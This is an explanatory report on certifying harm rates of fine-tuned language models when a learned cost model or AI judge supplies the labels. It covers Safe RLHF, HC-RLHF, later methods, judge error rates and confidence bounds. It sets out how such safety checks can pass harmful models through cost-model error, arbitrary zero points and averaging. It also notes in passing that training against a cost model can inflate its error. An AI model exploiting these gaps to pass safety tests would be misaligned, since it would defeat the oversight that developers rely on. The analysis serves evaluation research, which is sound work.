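# Certifying harm rates when a cost model or AI judge supplies the labels

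## Harm rates, cost models, judges and confidence bounds

A harm certificate is a statistical claim, at a stated level of confidence, that a language model produces harmful outputs no more often than some limit, or no more often than an earlier version of the same model. To obtain one, a developer samples outputs from the model, labels each as harmful or harmless, and uses the count to calculate how high the true rate could be. The calculation is standard, but reliable labels are hard to get. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers let other AI models supply most of the labels, and those models make mistakes. A certificate based on these labels can be correct about how often the labelling model classifies outputs as harmful but wrong about how often they are harmful.

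The numbers from here on come from one invented example. A developer has fine-tuned a language model, which means training an existing model further. The true harm rate is 2% for the reference model (the model before fine-tuning) and 3% for the fine-tuned model. An AI judge flags 80% of harmful outputs and passes 97% of harmless ones. The developer knows none of these rates and has to work from 1,000 human labels and 50,000 judge labels.

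### The harm rate

The harm rate θ is the probability that an output is harmful when one draws a prompt from a stated distribution, lets the model answer, and applies a stated human standard:

$$\theta = \Pr\{h(X,Y)=1\}, \qquad X \sim \mathcal{D},\quad Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid X).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, π is the model with its sampling settings, and $h$ equals 1 when the standard counts the answer as harmful. Changing $\mathcal{D}$ or $h$ can change θ even when the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that an observed harm rate is a joint property of the model, the way testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol.

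A clean result on test prompts places no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment unless something links the two prompt distributions, because the harm may come from prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never samples. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Measured by word overlap, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries (0.18 against 0.057). This comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle the question.

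Sampling settings can also change how many harmful answers a test finds. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one fixed prompt at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. They bound the probability of harm for a single prompt, which is a narrower target than θ. An "oracle" decides what is harmful, and it may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics works equally well for any of these, so the guarantee covers harm as defined by the oracle the tester chose.

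Even aеharm rate's unit, prompts or responses, needs to be stated. Kaur analyzes the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses per prompt. Readers can therefore estimate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. That standard is about as explicit as such standards get, yet the workers' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%. A definition of harm as "harmful according to humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans, what guidelines they follow, and how to settle a split vote.

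A developer has to fix both the prompts and the standard before looking at the results. Otherwise it can try several prompt sets, or relax the guidelines on a few borderline categories, and report the version that passes. The stated confidence applies only to one test chosen in advance, not to the best of several.

### How Safe RLHF separates cost from reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_1)-R(y_2))$, where $R$ is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number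 into a probability. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model it started as.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, and the two conflict. Asked how to become a serial killer, a model can give a full answer, which follows the instruction better, or refuse, which is safer. Dai and colleagues' method, Safe RLHF, collects the two judgments separately. Annotators mark each answer safe or unsafe, then rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores, with this loss:

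$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first expectation is the ordinary comparison loss, which depends only on differences between costs, so adding 100 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The second expectation sets the zero point, because it is small only when harmful answers have costs above zero and harmless answers have costs below zero. Dai and colleagues interpret it as comparing each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The cost model can therefore be used to label an answer as harmful when its cost exceeds zero.

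The cost models' labels are decent but far from perfect. Over three rounds of training, the models agreed with human rankings on 74% to 76% of test pairs. The sign of the cost matched the human safety label 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the second and third, after the team had added prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harm).

During reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every answer, but that is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average instead. A multiplier λ sets the weight of cost against reward. It rises when the average cost is too high and falls once the model meets the limit. Three rounds of training cut the share of answers that people labelled harmful from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the small instruction-following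 model used as the starting point, to 2.45%. Many of the evaluation prompts targeted specific kinds of harm, so neither figure estimates the harm rate in ordinary use.

A model can meet a limit on expected cost and still have a high harm rate. Costs are scores with no natural unit, and they can vary widely. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, measured an average cost of 10.63 for one fine-tuned model and −11.64 for the first-round Safe RLHF model, with standard deviations of 19.72 and 10.14. With costs this spread out, a low average can include many unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two answers that cost −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its answers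 are unsafe. In their experiment, nearly half the answers from a model that already met the limit were unsafe, and further training under the expected-cost limit made it no safer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a different objection. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the comparison loss still pushes one of them to a higher cost. This alone does little damage, since both costs can stay below zero and the classification terms push them there. It is more worrying that Safe RLHF's cost model scored two safe prompt-and-response pairs at 0.80 and 0.70, on the unsafe side, though two cases cannot establish an error rate. The paper proposes a classifier trained only on safety labels instead. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's raw scores as the cost signal and found that it improved harmlessness much less. But their result concerns training, where a graded signal helps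 the optimizer. A plain classifier may well be better for counting harmful outputs afterwards.

### Judges and their two error rates

A judge is any automated labeller of harm. One kind is a cost model with a threshold. Another is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives an output with written instructions and returns a verdict. It needs no training on harm labels for the task. Its standard for harm comes from the instructions and its earlier training, so a developer can revise the standard by editing the instructions, whereas a cost model would need new annotations. However, a prompted judge's verdicts are not based directly on human labels, and it usually has no adjustable threshold.

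A judge can err in two directions, and a harm rate needs both error rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of truly harmless outputs that it passes. In the running example, the 50,000 outputs from the fine-tuned model divide on average like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
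| Truly harmless | 1,455 | 47,045 | 48,500 |
| Total | 2,655 | 47,345 | 50,000 |

The 300 in the top row are harmful outputs that the judge missed. More than half of the flagged outputs are harmless, even though the specificity is 97%, because harmless outputs are far more common than harmful ones. The judge flags 5.31% of all outputs, which is the judged rate $p$, while the true harm rate is 3%.

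Youden's J condenses the two error rates into one number:

$$J = q_1 + q_0 - 1 = 0.80 + 0.97 - 1 = 0.77$$

J equals the flag rate among harmful outputs minus the flag rate among harmless ones, here 80% minus 3%, or 0.77. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge with J = 0 flags both groups equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. Accuracy is a poor substitute for J when harm is rare. The judge in the example is right on 96.5% of outputs, but a judge that flagged nothing would be right on 97% and have J = 0.

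*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared one trained harm classifier with three prompted judges on 596 human-labelled outputs. The published precision, recall (another name for sensitivity) and accuracy imply that about 270 of the outputs were harmful, and the specificities below follow from that estimate.

| Judge | Type | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls | trained classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
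| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | prompted | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompted | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | prompted | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The classifier rarely missed harm but raised many false alarms, while the two Qwen judges raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the harm. All three prompted judges are small models, old by the standards of late 2026, so the table doesn't show how a frontier model would score. It does show why a judge should be measured before it is trusted, since the verdicts alone would not have revealed a sensitivity of 6%.

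Measuring a judge's error rates requires a calibration set of outputs that have both a human label and a judge label. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate each error rate as the share of outputs the judge mislabels within the relevant human-labelled group. If the developer in the example labels 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, about 30 will be harmful, and the estimate of sensitivity will depend only on those 30. If the judge flags 24 of them, an exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 61% to 92%.

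In this report, "positive" means harmful, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), where a positive label marks a failure. Lee and colleagues instead count a correct answer as positive, so for a judge of harm, their sensitivity corresponds to specificity in this report, and vice versa. J is the same under both conventions.

Lee and colleagues also assume that a fixed protocol has settled any disagreement among the human annotators, and they treat the resulting labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the measured sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. This can be corrected if the annotators' own error rates are known and if, given the truth, the annotators and the judge err independently. Independence is doubtful for harm,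 because the same ambiguous outputs are likely to confuse both.

### Upper confidence bounds with perfect labels

Suppose for now that every label is right. The developer draws $n$ outputs independently and finds $k$ harmful ones. An upper confidence bound $U$ is a number, calculated from $n$ and $k$, that lies above the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The exact version, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the largest rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would still occur with probability at least δ:

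$$U = \sup\{\theta : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\theta) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) states that for $k<n$, the upper confidence bound equals the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which a spreadsheet can compute with one function call.

If a sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones, the formula simplifies to $U = 1-\delta^{1/n}$, which comes from setting the chance of such a sample, $(1-\theta)^n$, equal to δ. For 1,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.299%, close to the "rule of three" approximation of 3/n. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 outputs with none harmful, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound to audit false alarms in a detector of AI-written text.

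Now let the developer find 30 harmful outputs in 1,000, the expected count at a true rate of 3%. The 95% quantile of Beta(31, 970) is 4.05%. The familiar normal approximation gives a lower figure:

$$0.03 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} = 3.89\%$$

The model meets a 4% limit under the approximation but not under the exact bound. The exact bound is the better one to use, because a model with a true rate of exactly 4% produces 30 or fewer harmful outputs in about 5.8% of such samples, so a rule that certifies at 30 exceeds its allowed error rate of 5%. The approximation also fails when there are no harmful outputs, because it gives a bound of 0%.

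The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repeated audits, not the probability that this particular model is below the bound. It also depends on conditions that real audits often break. The model and sample size must be fixed before the audit starts, because stopping as soon as the count looks good requires a sequential method. The draws must also be independent, and prompts written from shared templates are not. Kaur calculates that families of ten related prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in a family, inflate the variance by a factor of 1.9. A thousand such prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

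Even with perfect labels, 1,000 outputs are too few to certify the fine-tuned model in the example reliably. The model meets the 4% limit, but the exact test certifies it only when 29 or fewer outputs are harmful, which happens a little less than half the time. With 50,000 perfect labels, the upper bound would be about 3.13% and the model would pass almost every time. This is why a judge that can label 50,000 outputs cheaply is attractive.

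### A fixed limit, or no worse than the reference

In the simpler kind of certificate, the developer sets a limit on the harm rate in advance and certifies the model if the upper bound does not exceed it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) built this kind of test into reinforcement learning. The user picks a floor on performance and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that floor with probability at most δ. If no candidate passes, it returns "No Solution Found". The paper used a fifth of its data to search for one candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. Testing two candidates on the same data and releasing whichever passed could double the error probability to 2δ, and a training run in effect compares far more than two.

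The other kind requires the new model's harm rate to be no higher than the reference's. It suits cases where nobody can justify a specific limit. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) criticizes constrained reinforcement learning for assuming that thresholds are known beforehand. It guarantees that a new policy does at least as well as the old one on every objective, up to a small tolerance. Because the guarantee applies to each objective separately, a gain in helpfulness can't offset a loss in safety.

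Showing that a model is no more harmful than a reference offers little reassurance if the reference is itself harmful. A model that gave harmful answers to half of the same prompts would count as no worse than the original Alpaca-7B. Comparisons also need more data, since both rates are uncertain. By Kaur's figures, at a harm rate of 1%, requiring 299 prompts with no harmful answers keeps the risk of false certification below 5%, while detecting a halving of that rate between two models with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model. In the running example, the fine-tuned model's harm rate is below 4% but above its reference's, so it could truthfully be certified as under 4% but not as no more harmful than its reference.

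When a model fails its test, the usual fallback is to keep the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of this sort to Safe RLHF and leaves the choice of fallback to the practitioner. A model may fail because it is too harmful or because the sample was too small, and the test result doesn't show which. If the certificate only requires a model to be no worse than the reference, keeping the reference is safe by definition. If it sets a fixed limit on harm, the reference can exceed that limit too, so the developer has to test it as well.

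## Stating what is certified when a learned cost model scores the harm

Chittepu and colleagues built HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe RLHF) by adding a final test to Safe RLHF. The procedure returns a fine-tuned model only if the model passes this test. During the test, a cost model scores every output and no person labels any. The method's theorem bounds the fine-tuned model's average cost. Inferring a harm rate from this bound requires assumptions about the cost model that the test cannot check.

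### From prompts to a certificate

The test follows the Seldonian framework, a general design for learning algorithms that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user supplies a function $g$, which is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\hat\pi) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

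where $\hat\pi$ is whatever the algorithm returns and the probability covers the random draw of its data. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable by convention.

One example from UMass Amherst concerns software that predicts university grades from entrance exam scores, using data on 43,303 students. Anyone can compare those predictions with the grades the students went on to get. Harmful outputs come with no such record, so HC-RLHF uses a cost model $C$ instead:

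$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big] - \tau$$

Here τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept, which Safe RLHF sets to 0.

The procedure starts by splitting the available prompts into a training set and a safety set. In their largest experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained on 72,000 prompts and held back 4,000. It then trains a candidate model to maximize reward under a stricter version of the cost limit:

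$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau$$

The first term is the average cost of sampled responses, and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ is their standard deviation. Safe RLHF constrains only the average. The extra margin is there because training checks the cost again and again on the same prompts while adjusting the model to lower it, so a candidate can look better on those prompts than it will on new ones. The size of the margin depends on the batch size $B$ and the number of safety prompts $m$:

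$$K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,k}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and a batch of 128 responses (32 on each of their four processors), $K$ is about 0.5, so the candidate's average cost has to be about half a standard deviation below the limit.

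Once training ends, the candidate answers the safety prompts, which it has never seen. The cost model scores the answers, and the procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost from the sample mean $\bar C$ and the sample standard deviation $s$:

$$U = \bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

If $U$ is at most τ, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". (The published algorithm compares $U$ with 0 whatever the value of τ. That works only for τ = 0. For a stricter limit such as −12, the developer has to subtract τ from every score first.)

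Suppose the 4,000 safety responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. With δ = 0.1, the bound is −0.5 + 0.20 = −0.30, so the model meets a limit of zero.

### Where the proof uses the cost model

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF meets the Seldonian condition if the average of the safety scores is normally distributed. The procedure returns an unacceptable model only when a candidate has $g > 0$ but the upper bound on its average cost is still within the limit. The true average cost then exceeds its upper bound, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid.

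For the bound to be valid, the scores must be independent and have the right average. They are independent because the safety prompts are drawn independently and were not used in training. They have the right average because $g$ is defined as the expected value of $C$ minus τ. The proof relies on the cost model only in this last step, and any other function would work as well. If $C$ counted the words in each response, the theorem would still hold, and HC-RLHF would certify that the model's responses average at most τ words.

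A certificate at δ = 0.1 means that the procedure had at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average score under this cost model, on prompts from this distribution, exceeds τ. That probability is taken over all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. If every candidate a developer trains is unacceptable, the test will reject at least 90% of them, but every model that passes will still be unacceptable.

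To see what the theorem leaves open, let $C^*(x,y)$ be the score that a perfect cost model would give on the same scale, and let $e = C^* - C$ be the learned model's error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C^*] = \mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[e].$$

HC-RLHF bounds the first term on the right but not the second. The average error depends on which outputs the fine-tuned model produces, so a value measured on another model's outputs may not apply. Training against the cost model can also increase the error.

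A small error in the cost model is enough to invalidate the guarantee. In the numerical example, if the population mean of the learned cost is −0.5 and the cost model scores outputs too low by 0.7 on average (7% of a standard deviation), the true average cost is +0.2 and the model being tested should fail. It passes about 39% of the time with 400 safety prompts and about 97% of the time with 4,000, against a nominal error rate of 10%. Adding prompts only makes the estimate of the cost model's average score more precise, without correcting the error in those scores.

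The normality assumption matters much less. With thousands of prompts, the average of the scores is close to normal unless a few extreme scores dominate it. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normality but requires costs to lie in a fixed range $[a,b]$:

$$U = \bar C + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

If costs lie between −40 and 40, this adds 1.36 to the average in the example instead of 0.20, and the model fails. An average of −0.5 would need roughly 29,500 safety prompts to pass. Using that many prompts would protect against odd score distributions but not against a wrong cost model.

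### Why zero cost need not be the edge of harm

A limit of τ = 0 makes sense only if a cost of zero marks the border between harmless and harmful. HC-RLHF trains its cost model with the comparison loss alone, which a constant added to every cost leaves unchanged. The added amount $b(x)$ can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt:

$$\big(C(x,y_w)+b(x)\big)-\big(C(x,y_l)+b(x)\big) = C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)$$

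The human comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the cost scale, either for the data set or for any single prompt. The average cost that HC-RLHF certifies shifts by the average of $b$.

Suppose a cost model assigns costs of 1 and 2 to two harmless recipes, −2 to bomb-making instructions, and −5 to a refusal to provide them. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy on comparisons is 100%. If a language model receives the recipe and bomb prompts equally often and answers with the first recipe and the instructions, its average cost is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though half its outputs are harmful.

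Safe RLHF's loss includes classification terms that tie a cost of zero to human safety labels. HC-RLHF leaves them out. Chittepu and colleagues prefer the standard comparison loss, saying that the classification terms artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. Omitting the terms is reasonable for a model that only has to rank answers, but HC-RLHF's safety test still uses zero as its limit, and the paper's plots still mark every response with a positive cost as harmful.

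In a later paper from the same group, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a cost model with the comparison loss and used it to score responses from Qwen2.5-3B after ordinary instruction tuning but before any safety training. The average cost was already about zero, the limit that HC-RLHF uses by default, yet the cost model counted only 55% of the responses as safe.

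*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that zero is an unreliable boundary between safe and unsafe costs, even with the classification terms. Its example has two safe responses, one with a cost of −0.9 and the other slightly more harmful. Five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons get twice the weight of the labels, and the loss is lowest when the second response has a cost of about +0.1, which is on the unsafe side. However, the example counts each label once and treats all ten comparisons as comparisons between these two responses. In the loss that Liu and colleagues write out for Safe RLHF, every comparison includes both responses' labels again. Comparisons and labels then have equal weight, and the loss is lowest when the second response has a cost of −0.45, which is safe.

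The same paper's measurements are harder to dismiss. Pandit and coauthors collected 1,000 responses from their own model, and Safe RLHF's cost model classified 230 of them as safe. Human reviewers judged at least 842 safe, and the cost model gave a positive cost to at least 625 of those. The prompts came from a test set that includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and a cost of zero may be closer to where people divide safe from unsafe on prompts like those Dai and colleagues used. Still, fitting the zero point to human labels on one set of responses evidently did not make it match human labels on another.

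### Average cost and the frequency of harm

Even if zero were in the right place, very safe answers could still offset unsafe ones in the average, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". In the example above, the model passed with an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. If its costs are normally distributed, 48% of its outputs have a positive cost.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) states the general result for a quantity $Z$ that is never negative, such as the severity of harm. A limit on the average, $\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\mu$, still allows $Z$ to exceed a threshold $t$ with probability $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha t<\mu$. For instance, if $Z$ equals 6 with probability 0.15 and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.9, which meets a limit of 1, but it exceeds 5 in 15% of cases. By Markov's inequality, the limit of 1 does keep the probability of exceeding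 5 below 20%.

Because learned costs can be negative, any share of outputs below 100% can have positive costs even when the average cost is zero. For example, the average is zero if 99% of outputs have a cost of +1 and 1% have a cost of −99. A stricter limit helps in practice but doesn't remove the problem. In the 2026 experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, Safe RLHF trained toward an average cost of −10, and 7% of the resulting outputs still had positive costs.

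To certify a rate, the developer can count how many costs exceed zero instead of averaging them, then apply the exact binomial bound, which does not assume normality. In the running example, the judge flags about 2,655 of 50,000 outputs, and the 95% upper bound on the judged rate is about 5.5%. This bound is valid for how often the judge flags outputs, but the true harm rate is 3%, and judging more outputs would not reveal it.

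### What the HC-RLHF experiments measured

Chittepu and colleagues applied their method to three language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public data set in which people compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness.

To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, resampling 1,000 training prompts each time, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unacceptable on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would give a 95% upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%, on the failure rate, just under the 10% that the theorem allows. However, the trials were not fully independent, because they resampled the same data.

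The experiment also included no candidate that the test should have rejected, so a test that approved everything would have had the same record. The training margin probably explains this, since it pushes the average cost about half a standard deviation below the limit, while passing the final test with 4,000 prompts requires only 0.02 standard deviations. A harder trial would run the test on candidates whose average cost is slightly above the limit and count how many pass.

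A second experiment varied the limit for Llama-3.2-3B, with one training run per setting:

| Limit τ on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that single runs cannot establish a failure rate. The result still suggests that the margin works as intended, because Safe RLHF targets the limit directly and can miss it. The result doesn't show how much harm the stricter limits prevent, since the units of cost have no fixed meaning.

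In both experiments, the cost model supplied the training signal, scored the safety test, and decided what counted as a failure. An error in the cost model would therefore affect all three stages in the same direction and would not show up in the results.

The only outside check came from a prompted judge, which the main text calls GPT-4 and an appendix identifies as gpt-4o-mini. On 100 test prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's Llama response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. For Qwen2.5-3B, the counts were 49, 33 and 18. If the two methods were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur about 6% and 10% of the time, respectively, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate. These comparisons don't give a harm rate for either model. Neither the main text nor the appendices include any human labels on the trained models' outputs. The only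 human judgments are the BeaverTails comparisons, which people made on other models' answers before HC-RLHF training began.

### Whether later designs close the gap

Three later methods each change part of this arrangement. The first, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), comes from the 2026 paper that reported the average cost of zero. It compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new model's costs exceed any given threshold no more often than the reference model's do. If that held, the frequency of costs above the harm border could not rise, and nobody would need to know where the border was, provided it was the same for every prompt.

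If the border varies by prompt, dominance loses this property. Suppose the reference has costs of 0 and 1 on two prompts and the new model has costs of 1 and 0. The two distributions are identical. Adding 10 to every cost on the first prompt does not change the comparison loss, but it changes the distributions to {10, 1} for the reference and {11, 0} for the new model, which no longer dominates. The difference in average cost on the same prompts stays the same because the added amount cancels.

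RAD also enforces something weaker than dominance. With $Q(q)$ as the cost below which a share $q$ of outputs fall, training requires

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where the subscript plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The constraint adds up the places where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse. If every reference output costs 0, and the new model's outputs cost −20 in 90% of cases and +30 in the rest, the integral is 18. This comfortably meets the paper's setting of κ = 10, though the share of outputs with positive cost has risen from none to 10%. Chittepu and colleagues note that the quantity does not certify dominance by itself, and they expect the unfavourable differences to shrink as training proceeds.

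In the RAD experiments, the cost model counted 88% to 97% of outputs as safe across seven versions of RAD, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The version that uses only the tenth of outputs with the highest cost scores did best. Its advantage over Safe RLHF mostly disappeared when GPT-4o-mini compared their responses to HarmBench prompts, with the RAD version winning 28.6% of comparisons and losing 24.9%. RAD has no final test with a confidence level, and the experiments again include no human labels on outputs.

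*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the comparison-trained cost model with a classifier. Pandit and coauthors fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 2,500 prompt-and-response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, giving it a definite scale and a midpoint tied to human labels. This addresses the comparison-trained model's lack of a fixed zero. It also changes the human standard, because the labellers marked any potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

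The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about training. The method maximizes average reward minus λ times the amount by which average learned cost exceeds a limit $d$. If rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, then the best possible model under this objective has an average learned cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$. The published proof assumes that average reward is not negative; if it can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the minimum λ doubles. The theorem bounds the average of a learned score at the exact optimum, which real training may not reach, and it involves no sample of outputs and no confidence level.

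Unlike the other papers, this one includes human checks of the outputs. The classifier passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the fine-tuned model, and human reviewers judged 56 of those unsafe, so the harm rate in this sample was at least 5.6%. The results table gives no human verdicts on the 102 responses that the classifier flagged, so the rate could have been as high as 15.8%. On the same prompts, the classifier passed 786 of Safe RLHF's responses, of which 72 (9.2%) were unsafe, compared with 6.2% of the passed responses from the fine-tuned model. The share of harmful responses among those passed evidently depends on which model produced them.

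Entesari and Fazlyab constrain a probability from the start. Their chance-constrained fine-tuning is meant to stop a model from losing its safety training while it learns a new task. They take a fixed set of prompts with safe answers and measure how much less likely each answer becomes under the new model $\pi$ than under the reference:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x), \qquad \Pr(\Delta\le t)\ge 1-\alpha$$

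With their settings, $t=0.1$ and α = 0.05, at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability. This rules out the averaging problem. But the constraint only limits drops in the probability of particular written answers, and a long answer may have started with a probability of one in a million. Nearly all of the model's other possible answers remain free to change. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this limitation and suggest scoring the model's own outputs in future work, which would again require a learned judge.

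Harm was measured by running a trained classifier, beaver-dam-7b, on answers to 700 harmful prompts. In one experiment, half of the data for the new task was harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B raised the share of flagged answers from 35.0% to 54.6%, while the constrained method kept it at 34.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the constrained method also stayed near its reference, at 77.6% against 78.6%. But that reference was the model after safety training, and the classifier had flagged only 55.3% of its answers before that training. Either the safety training made this model more harmful or the classifier misjudged the new style of answer, and it is impossible to tell which without human labels.

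### The case for certifying a learned cost

Chittepu and colleagues defend their guarantee by comparing it with Safe RLHF. Under Safe RLHF, a developer cannot reliably know in advance whether a given limit and amount of data will produce a model that meets the limit, even by the cost model's own scores. HC-RLHF fixes that problem. It controls sampling error, works without knowledge of the prompt distribution, and can decline to return a model. If a developer has good independent reasons to trust the cost model, the test lets them claim, with a known error rate, that the trained model meets the harm limit. A failed test is also informative, because a model that cannot meet the limit on the cost model it was trained against probably needs another look.

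Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of the argument in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several answers and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. When learned cost models evaluated the answers, a larger λ clearly reduced harm. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, λ made almost no difference. They traced this to how the evaluators separate helpfulness from harmlessness. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the learned models. They recommend the learned models for checking whether a method meets its safety limit.

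The low correlation with helpfulness shows that the learned cost measures something other than general quality, but not that it measures harm, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with helpfulness. The disagreement could mean that GPT-4o-mini overlooked a real improvement, or that the selected answers scored better without being less harmful. A few hundred human labels on those answers would help considerably in determining which.

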